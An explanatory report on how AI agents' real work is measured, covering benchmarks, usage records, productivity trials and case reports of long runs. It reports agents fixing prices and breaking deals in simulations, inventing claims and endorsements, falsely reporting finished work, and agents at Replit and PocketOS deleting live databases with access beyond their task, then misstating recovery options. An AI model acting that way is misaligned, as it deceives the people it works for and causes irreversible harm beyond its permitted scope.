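The main results look like this:

| Standard | Who judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good as a professional's version (GDPval) | Professionals in the same field, without knowing who made it | About 74% of comparisons for the top model in later results |
| Acceptable to a paying client (Remote Labor Index) | Human evaluators | 15.8% of projects for the best model in July 2026 |
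| Good enough to merge (SWE-bench Verified) | Project maintainers | About half of the changes that passed the tests |
| As good as an employee's work (Epoch AI) | Epoch AI | No tasks in November 2026 |

The studies also used different tasks, models and harnesses, so the standards alone do not explain these differences. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare agents with professionals, but the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects often require 3D models, video or audio, which are harder for current agents than documents and spreadsheets.

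The effect of the standard is clearer when people judge the same work by two standards. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the code that had passed its tests. In Epoch's November round, two Claude models met Epoch's standard for a contractor on a data centre analysis, but not its standard for an employee.

Suppose an agent moves the ten countries' billing systems, and a contractor does the same job separately. Nine of the agent's versions pass the tests, seven are at least as good as the contractor's, an engineer would merge five unchanged, and two include the documentation and recovery plan that the company expects from its own staff. The agent's success rate is 90%, 70%, 50% or 20%, depending on the standard.

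The result of a comparison also depends on the quality of the contractor's work. The agent could win all ten comparisons against a careless contractor without producing anything the company could use, or lose all ten to an excellent contractor even though its own versions were good enough. A company deciding whether to use the agent's work without further changes needs to know the acceptance rate.

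### Graders and sample sizes

People disagree about quality, and their time is expensive, so researchers would like to use AI judges instead. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. It adjusted the judge to match human decisions on four earlier agents, then tested it on two newer models:

| Model | Success according to people | Success according to the AI judge |
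|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it may help to track progress, but it greatly overstated how much work a client would accept. Judging these projects requires skill with professional software, which agents lack. A judge that cannot open the bathroom model and inspect its shape will not detect that the picture is fake. OpenAI had a similar but smaller problem with GDPval, where its automatic grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

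Human grading limits the number of tasks, which makes scores less precise. Claude Fable 5's score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes in 240 projects. If those projects are a random sample of similar freelance work, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 21%. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on only five more projects than GPT-5.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missing results also affect scores. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an early report on Claude Fable 5, gave 16.1% because evaluators had judged only 218 projects. If the agent had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%.

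Epoch's sample is much smaller. An agent that completes none of 11 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 24% on similar work, at 95% confidence. Testing six models helps little, because they may all fail for the same reasons. METR's 296 pull requests are a larger sample, but only four maintainers reviewed them, so one unusually strict reviewer could noticeably lower the acceptance rate.

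### The value of work that needs repair

Work that fails all these standards can still save time. Let $R$ be the time a person needs to review the agent's result, $q$ the chance that it is acceptable and $F$ the average time to repair it if it is not. The expected human time is

$$R + (1-q)F$$

An engineer might need 16 hours to do the billing move, 2 hours to review an agent's attempt at it, and 6 hours to repair an attempt that isn't acceptable. With an agent whose work is acceptable 50% of the time, the engineer would spend 5 hours on average. Even if every attempt needed repair, the engineer would spend 8 hours instead of 16.

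The saving disappears if the faults are hard to find. An engineer who has to reconstruct why the agent made each change may take longer than doing the move alone, and any fault the engineer misses causes problems later. The misinterpreted token limit in Epoch's test is this kind of fault, because someone who read only the conclusions could easily have believed them. People Managing People therefore considers the cost of the human help agents need a more useful measure than their completion rate.

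The person who receives the work must also be able to repair it. An engineer can fix the refund code, but a client who pays a freelancer for a 3D model may not know how to use 3D modeling software. For that client, a model that is 82% right may be worth nothing.

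## Records and trials of agents in everyday use

A company whose staff use agents every day can check its records to see how often the agents finished the work and how often someone had to step in. OpenAI has published such records for its own researchers, and METR has run trials that compare developers' working time with and without AI. Both cover work that people wanted done, but people also chose which work to give the agents, and their choices affect almost every figure.

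### OpenAI's record of its own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company's research staff use coding agents. An AI classifier judged from their sessions whether the agent had done what the researcher asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

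A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed in November. It used an updated method, so its figures are not directly comparable with September's. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
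|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users.

These differences make the trend hard to interpret. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from 10% to 50% of the tasks, the average success rate would rise from 30% to 52% even if the agents did not improve. OpenAI measured a rise of about that size for tasks of two to four hours. It cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, and its September report lists monitoring among the uses that had grown notably since January. Better agents probably explain part of the rise, but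 the published figures do not show how much.

Selection may also explain why success falls so slowly with length. The second band covers tasks twice as long as the first. Given the 46% success rate on the shorter tasks, the half-life model predicts 21% on the longer ones, but the actual rate was 35%. Researchers may give agents only the long tasks that look suitable and do the rest themselves.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes, as OpenAI did in September, can shift the reported success rate in either direction. If 35 of 100 tasks succeed, 35 fail and 30 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 35% to 65%. Unclear cases may be especially common in research, where it can take weeks to find out whether an experiment was sound.

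OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because the intern can ask for help and the 35% rate includes only work done without help. But the announcement does not mean that researchers can hand over several days' work and expect to get it back finished.

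The September report includes one sign of success that does not depend on the classifier. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Agents have probably solved many of these problems, but the decline does not show how often their answers were right.

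### Longer runs, heavier use and more code

Companies often publish figures on how much their agents do, which are easier to collect than success rates. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. By October, the average was 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The median researcher's daily use, valued at list prices, rose from just over $600 to $2,400 over the same period. OpenAI notes that switching to more expensive models can raise the dollar figure even if the agents do no more work.

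Running time is a poor indicator of completion. An agent may run longer because its task is harder, because its user has stopped checking on it, or because it keeps repeating a repair that does not work. By OpenAI's October figures, a researcher who switched from two-to-four-hour tasks to four-to-eight-hour tasks would give agents about twice as much work per task, but the share completed without help would fall from 46% to 35%. If the billing agent runs for six hours instead of 50 minutes, its owner cannot tell from that alone whether refunds work.

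The same problem affects counts of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Shipped code has at least passed whatever checks the company applies, but agents may write longer code for the same job, and the count includes code that someone later has to fix.

According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% cannot be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is the success rate on tasks that researchers had already chosen to delegate.

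When Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI nevertheless wrote most of the company's production code. Both can be true because an agent can write nearly all of a change and still need a person to point out the right file. The 88% figure shows that fully independent changes were a small minority, but it is not a failure rate.

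OpenAI's researchers value their agents despite the failures. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". An agent that often fails can still save time overall, but success rates do not measure how much.

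### METR's trials with software developers

METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 to measure how much time AI saved developers. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers believed AI had saved them about a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

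That result is now mainly of historical interest, since both the models and the way developers use them have changed. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Trial and group | Time needed with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
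| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks AI probably saved these developers more time than the estimates suggest, because the trial missed many of the cases where AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made doing such tasks by hand less attractive.

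Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it cuts the total by 20%, from 40 hours to 32. If the developer withholds two of those four tasks from a trial, the measured saving on the remaining eight is 12.5%. If the developer withholds all four, the measured saving is zero. Random assignment cannot correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

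Other problems arose after the assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest of them, the average time without AI would look too short. Developers who used agents also worked on other things while they waited. If an agent spends three hours on the billing move and the engineer pays attention to it for 30 minutes, it is unclear which time to record.

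TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation, since developers held back tasks of that kind. The reanalysis does not estimate the speedup on the tasks they held back, which may be the ones where AI saves the most time.

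METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this trial design "now unreliable". METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but make it even harder to recruit people who rely on AI. METR could also give everyone fixed tasks, but developers would then no longer choose their own work.

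#### Estimates from transcripts and surveys

METR has also tried methods that don't require anyone to work without AI. In one, METR (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. The model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The ratio of this estimate to the time staff had spent, called the savings factor, ranged from about 1.5 to 13 depending on the person. METR regards these figures as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

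One reason is that people take on different work when AI makes it quick. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. Building it without AI would have taken much longer, but the researcher might never have done so because the dashboard matters little to the project. The time saved therefore overstates the value gained.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It found public results of the work for only two of them, and concluded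 that both had overstated the gain.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was far from random. The survey is still useful evidence that technical workers believe they benefit, but the first trial showed that such beliefs can be very wrong.

### The gap between benchmark and workplace horizons

Naam used the records from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. The ratios given earlier, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, compare 80% horizons for matching models. For *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecast that AI would rapidly take over AI research, the ratios are 111 and 114.

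Naam also compared the workplace figures with an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September 2026. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies workplace horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

These short horizons are roughly what OpenAI's own success rates imply, even though the agents complete 46% of tasks of two to four hours. The table below is based on a curve of METR's type, drawn through the two success rates for each month, with the tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two bands. The last row is based on the assumption that the ratio of 33 also refers to a workplace horizon of 12 minutes, with the result converted to 50% success using METR's average slope of 0.6.

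| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers' tasks, March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| OpenAI researchers' tasks, October | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| Benchmark estimate implied by Naam's ratio | 33 hours | 6.6 hours |

The gap is large at both success rates, about 24 times at 80% and 15 times at 50%. The choice of success rate matters even more for the trend. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, and in this table, too, it grows by only 30% in seven months. The 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold over the same period, doubling about every five months, which is close to the 4.3 months Moss estimated from METR's data. These calculations are rough because there are only two points per month, and the 80% horizons lie far below the range of the data. Changes in delegation may also have inflated the growth.

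#### Weaknesses in the comparison

The benchmark side of the comparison is indirect. Any error in how Epoch AI's capability index, ECI, relates to METR's measurements carries over into the ratios, and METR's measurements are themselves unreliable for the longest horizons. The ratios also depend heavily on the choice of model. OpenAI's ratio is 33 with a matching model and 133 with the best models of September. One objection Naam lists to his article is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. He used little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable records.

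METR and OpenAI also define success differently. METR's tests have no user who could step in. OpenAI's November figures count a task as a success only if no one intervened, though a researcher may step in just to add a requirement or change direction. If more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still involved an intervention in October, as in the September report, agents succeeded on over 70% of all tasks of that length when people could help. An 80% horizon that allowed such help would be much longer than 16 minutes, but it would no longer measure independent work.

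Of the objections Naam lists, the strongest may be that some workplace tasks are impossible. Researchers sometimes ask for an analysis of data that don't exist, or for a fix to a method that cannot work. METR's suite should contain few of these, because people have completed most of its tasks. Suppose 15% of workplace tasks are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6, this cuts the 80% horizon by a factor of five, from 3.2 hours to 39 minutes. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent or person can succeed on 80% of tasks at any length.

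A factor of five would reduce Naam's ratio of 33 to about 7. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap, but they would have to be a considerable share of the tasks to explain all of it. The rest could easily come from differences between the tasks. METR expects horizons to differ greatly between kinds of work, so a short horizon inside OpenAI is consistent with its measurements, though it contradicts forecasts that apply METR's horizons directly to ordinary research.

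Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite, though people disagree about why. The evidence that a gap exists is thus much stronger than the evidence for its exact size. To measure the gap directly, researchers would have to give the same agent METR's tasks and a random sample of workplace tasks, time people on both sets, and apply the same rule about human help to both. The human attempts would also show how many of the workplace tasks people could finish.

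## Case reports of very long runs and of serious failures

The records in the previous section cover many tasks but describe none closely, whereas a case report follows one run or accident in detail. Case reports can prove that something is possible, and they often show step by step how a failure happened, but they can't show how often such successes or failures occur because people mostly write about striking cases. If 20 companies each try a run with a 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a success to publish.

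Counts of accidents have a similar weakness, because nobody knows how many chances agents had to do damage or how many accidents companies kept to themselves. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a tally by a security company, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. That is about one case in 53 if agents had 10,000 comparable chances to do damage, and about one in 53,000 if they had 10 million.

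### From a simulated vending machine to a real shop

In 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, introduced Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business without human help. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* summarises the rules of the second version, in which the agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt after missing ten daily payments. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, stock the machine and set prices. Some suppliers overcharge, deliver late or go out of business.

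A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output. That output would fill the agent's 69,000-token context window roughly 900 to 1,400 times, so the agent needs notes to keep track of its business. The score is the bank balance after a simulated year, which Epoch AI lists as an average of five runs.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulation in which three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. They soon began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. A score based on money alone does not penalise price-fixing, which could get a real company prosecuted.

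In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested an agent on similar work in a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius and running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, and people from Andon Labs restocked the fridge. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius for the job.

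Some of the errors were simple business mistakes. Claudius did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Its steepest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also gave discounts to many people who asked, announced it would end discount codes, and offered them again within days. Claudius also claimed to be a person who would deliver products while wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what triggered this claim.

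Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. The agent, Claudius, could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. One of the most effective changes was requiring it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer.

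Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the new agent ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

The two phases do not show how much of the improvement came from better models, because the tools and instructions also changed and employees had grown tired of asking for discounts. Employees found other ways to get the agents into trouble, and a person had to step in each time. The agents agreed to fix a price for onions to be delivered in January, a kind of contract that US law has banned since 1958. Claudius offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and later announced that another employee had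 been elected chief executive.

In the real shop, Claudius had most trouble with its own customers, a problem that the simulation had mostly missed, although Vending-Bench 2 does include dishonest suppliers. Good results in simulation also may not carry over to other businesses. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Gemini lost $6,000 running a café in Stockholm before a GPT model replaced it. Models may also recognise a simulation and behave differently in it, while nobody can rerun a real shop under the same conditions. Andon Labs now tries to avoid both problems by copying the state of a real business into a simulation.

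Agents have done even worse when they had to find customers themselves. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent received a working iPhone app, $350 and 24 hours to make the business grow. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got a computer, $300 and the instruction to make as much money as possible. None had any revenue after 72 hours, though that is too short a time to judge whether an agent can build a business. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and spammed them, and almost all the agents spent most of the time in a sleep mode they had chosen.

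### Software and proofs built over days or weeks

Three long runs from 2026 are documented in enough detail to compare. Carlini describes the first in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Lin describes the second in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, and Anthropic describes the third.

| | C compiler | Web browser | Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Cursor | Anthropic |
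| Agents | 16 | Hundreds | Dozens |
| Duration | Two weeks | Close to a week | 11 days |
| Code written | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines | 13 million lines |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Not stated | About $300,000 at list prices |
| Main checker | Test suites and an existing compiler | Another agent | A proof-checking program |

#### The C compiler

A compiler turns a program's source code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini specified the goal and parts of the compiler's design, then spent most of his effort on tests and other feedback, because agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests are faulty. Each agent claimed a task by writing a file to a shared folder, so that no two agents worked on the same one.

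This worked well while there were many separate failing tests. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, which is one large task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the Linux files and the agents' compiler for the rest, which were chosen at random. If the resulting system failed, the fault was probably in the files compiled with the agents' compiler, so different agents could look for different bugs.

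The finished compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of most test suites. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created widely used compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. But the compiler cannot replace GCC. On ordinary PC processors, it still relies on GCC for the code used in the first stage of starting Linux, because its own version took up over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with every optimisation switched off. Towards the end of the project, new features and repairs often broke working features, and Carlini could not fully fix several remaining faults.

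Such runs can cost much less. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (Cheng, 2026) reports that agents using DeepSeek V4 Flash built another C compiler in just over 120 hours for $44 in token charges. The compiler passed every test in one suite and most of the tests in two others. Cheng does not report that it can build Linux, so the two prices are not directly comparable.

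#### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes coding tools, first let agents with equal status coordinate through a shared file. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. They also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then had some agents plan the work and others carry it out, while a judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. Cursor had to experiment extensively with the prompts, which Lin considers more important than the model or harness.

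The browser could display web pages, but with visible errors. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), a repost of Willison's review, describes a garbled tab name and a huge plus icon floating near Google's search button. Fortune (2026) called the system buggy, incomplete and not ready for business use. Lin gives the number of lines of code and a screenshot but no test results, so a reader cannot tell how much of a browser the agents built.

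Two smaller Cursor projects are easier to judge. In one, agents spent over three weeks moving the company's own product to a different software framework, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. The result passed automatic checks but still needed careful review. In the other, an agent made a video tool 25 times faster, and Cursor merged the code.

#### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of that proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every logical step. The agents had a known argument to follow and a large library of existing proofs to build on. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally suggested priorities, but contributed none of the mathematics.

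The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group, helped build. The platform records which statements depend on which others, so an agent can see what is still unproved and choose its next task. Anthropic also describes a new harness and did not repeat the run with and without the platform, although The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calls the platform the only thing that changed.

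Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives two examples from the last day in which a reviewing agent approved a false statement and another agent caught the mistake. In one of them, the reviewer argued that a case must work, but the second agent calculated it and found a counterexample.

When the platform marked the whole theorem as proved, an agent told the team that this was not yet final, because the platform had checked each statement separately. Anthropic then had the complete proof rechecked outside the platform. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a five-year project to formalise the same theorem, also compiled the code and looked for tricks. The Next Web reports that he thought it extremely unlikely that the agents had cheated.

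Buzzard's check mattered because even proof checkers have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the same theorem. Anthropic's proof also passed two independent external checkers. The main remaining problem is the form of its code, which takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Lean's main mathematics library and can't be added to that library as it stands. The Next Web's cost estimate of $300,000 covers only output tokens, at the public price of a comparable model.

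### Open-ended goals in the AI Village

In the AI Village, a public project run by the organisation Sage, agents spend days or weeks pursuing goals that no proof checker can verify, such as "raise money for charity". Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and they share a group chat. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Tekofsky) reviews 16 goals that 19 models worked on between April and December 2025, for 20 to 80 hours each.

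The agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, with help from people in the chat. Later, almost on their own, they sold $200 worth of merchandise, gained 98 newsletter subscribers and recruited 39 people for an experiment. They met the recruitment goal but could learn little from the experiment because it had no control group.

False completion took several forms. Claude Opus 4 said it had finished more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction of them. Gemini 3 Pro emptied its inbox, as instructed, by archiving every message. In a chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that used a chess program instead of choosing their own moves. Claude agents also tried to send about 300 emails promoting their projects, and most of the emails contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. AI Digest's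 *What Do We Tell the Humans?* also found made-up endorsements and user numbers in such emails.

Reading the agents' reasoning would not have caught all of their false claims. In 109,000 summaries of that reasoning, the organisers found 64 cases in which an agent said it would make something up and then did. Many other false claims came with no such statement. For example, the model o3 often filled gaps with plausible placeholder data and later treated it as real.

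When o3 referred to a 93-person contact list that did not exist, every agent in the group came to believe it was real, and they lost more than eight hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks blaming software bugs for its own misplaced clicks. GPT-5 and o3 spent weeks on spreadsheets instead of their assigned goals.

Newer models did better. GPT-5.2 had shown none of o3's characteristic failures by the end of 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 worked almost twice as fast as Claude Sonnet 3.7. But there was only one copy of each model, with its own memory, so a habit may come from that copy's history rather than from the model. Tekofsky calls the results "existence proofs". She also notes that in a few trials a single agent did about as well as the whole group.

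### Deleted databases

The best-known failures happened in seconds. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin had spent nine days building an app with an agent from the software company Replit, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He had ordered a freeze on all changes. But the agent could still reach the live database, and it deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reports.

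Lemkin said the agent then fabricated reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible, according to SFist (2025). But Replit's documentation described a way to restore an earlier version, including the database, according to The Stack. Vanlightly reports that Lemkin tried this despite the agent's advice and got the data back. Replit's chief executive said that an agent working on a development version should never have been able to delete live data.

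In April 2026, a similar accident hit PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane), by the company's founder, reports that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 found a mismatched login credential during a routine task in a test environment. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed deletions, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*.

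The agent took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the live database and its recent backups. When asked to explain, it listed the safety rules it had broken. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway's chief executive helped restore the data, but ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that full reconstruction would take weeks. The Verge advises caution about the details because some come from the agent's own account.

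That caution applies to any agent's explanation of its own failure. When Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", it was generating a plausible answer to a question, which is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. It is easier to establish that, in both cases, an agent that was supposed to leave live data alone had the access to delete it.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a developer gave Claude Opus 5 unrestricted access, and it mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The agent reported what had happened and took the blame, but backups restored only part of the data.

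### Are the successes undetected failures?

In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026), a software development trainer, argues that most apparent successes are "silent failing", in which the agent's work is broken and nobody has noticed. Gorman says that Anthropic's compiler and Cursor's browser did not work, and that there is no corroborated evidence of reliable autonomy on long tasks.

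The criticism fits Cursor's browser better than Carlini's compiler, because Cursor published too little to show what worked. The compiler did build Linux, and Carlini listed its main faults, so those failures were not silent. But Carlini shares the concern, warning that it is easy to see tests pass and wrongly assume the job is done. The AI Village provides clearer examples of silent failure, since several agents reported work they had not done and other agents believed them.

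The Fermat proof is the strongest counterexample to Gorman's claim, because people and programs outside the team of agents checked the finished proof. But the claim is about reliability, and one success after several failed attempts does not show that the next run would succeed. Anthropic and Cursor do not report how often the same set-up succeeds in any of the three projects.

The compiler and the proof shared several features that the failed businesses lacked. Each had an exact goal and an existing human solution to compare the work with. The agents could divide the job into small pieces and test each one. They kept a shared record of the remaining work, and something other than the agent that did the work determined whether it was correct.

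In *Harness-of-Harness*, Hu (2026) tested a design with several of these features. Agents add small, testable pieces to a program over repeated rounds. They run tests as they code, and a separate evaluation follows. After three rounds, average scores on three software benchmarks were 52% higher, in relative terms, than with the same coding harnesses alone. Some of the gain may come simply from the extra rounds of work.

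Gorman's preferred way to find silent failures is mutation testing, in which someone puts errors into working code to see whether the tests catch them. For the billing move, an engineer could change euros to cents in one country's refund code. If every test still passes, the agent could have made the same mistake without anyone noticing.

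## Where general-purpose agents do better than specialised models, and where they do worse

The agents in the previous section used general-purpose models to run shops, write a compiler and formalise a proof. Much paid work is less varied. A company that handles the same kind of case thousands of times could use a narrower system, which may be cheaper and more accurate but needs its own training, testing and upkeep.

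People call three different things "narrow":

- A domain model learns mainly from the data of one field. Some domain models are language models with extra medical training. Others, such as weather models, don't work with language at all.
- A small tuned model has extra training for one job, such as sorting the requests that patients send to a hospital.
- A fixed workflow is ordinary software that calls a model at set points. The model it calls can be a general one.

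For the billing move, a workflow might search for every call to the old library, have a model rewrite each one and run the tests, always in that order. An agent could also find that the Swiss system has no tests and write some. Workflows generally give up this flexibility for greater reliability, according to *STELLAR* (2026), which describes a system for tuning file storage.

### Programming and mathematics contests

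*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a specialised system, o1-ioi, with a later, more general model, o3. OpenAI built o1-ioi by giving its reasoning model o1 extra training on programming and adding a strategy designed by people. The system generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. OpenAI used no such strategy for o3. It submitted the 50 attempts, out of 1,024, that had used the most computation.

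| System | Rating on the contest site CodeForces | Score at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, but the next general model, o3, was another 510 points ahead. o3 also had much more training, so the comparison does not show that the strategy was useless, but it does show how quickly a better model can overtake one with a hand-built strategy. o3 had even learned part of the strategy by itself, often writing a slow, simple program to check the answers of its faster one.

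Specialisation still helps weaker models catch up. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues used a similar method of generating, grouping and ranking programs to reach a gold-medal score at IOI 2025 with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, 2025). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines training on contest problems with repeated refinement of answers.

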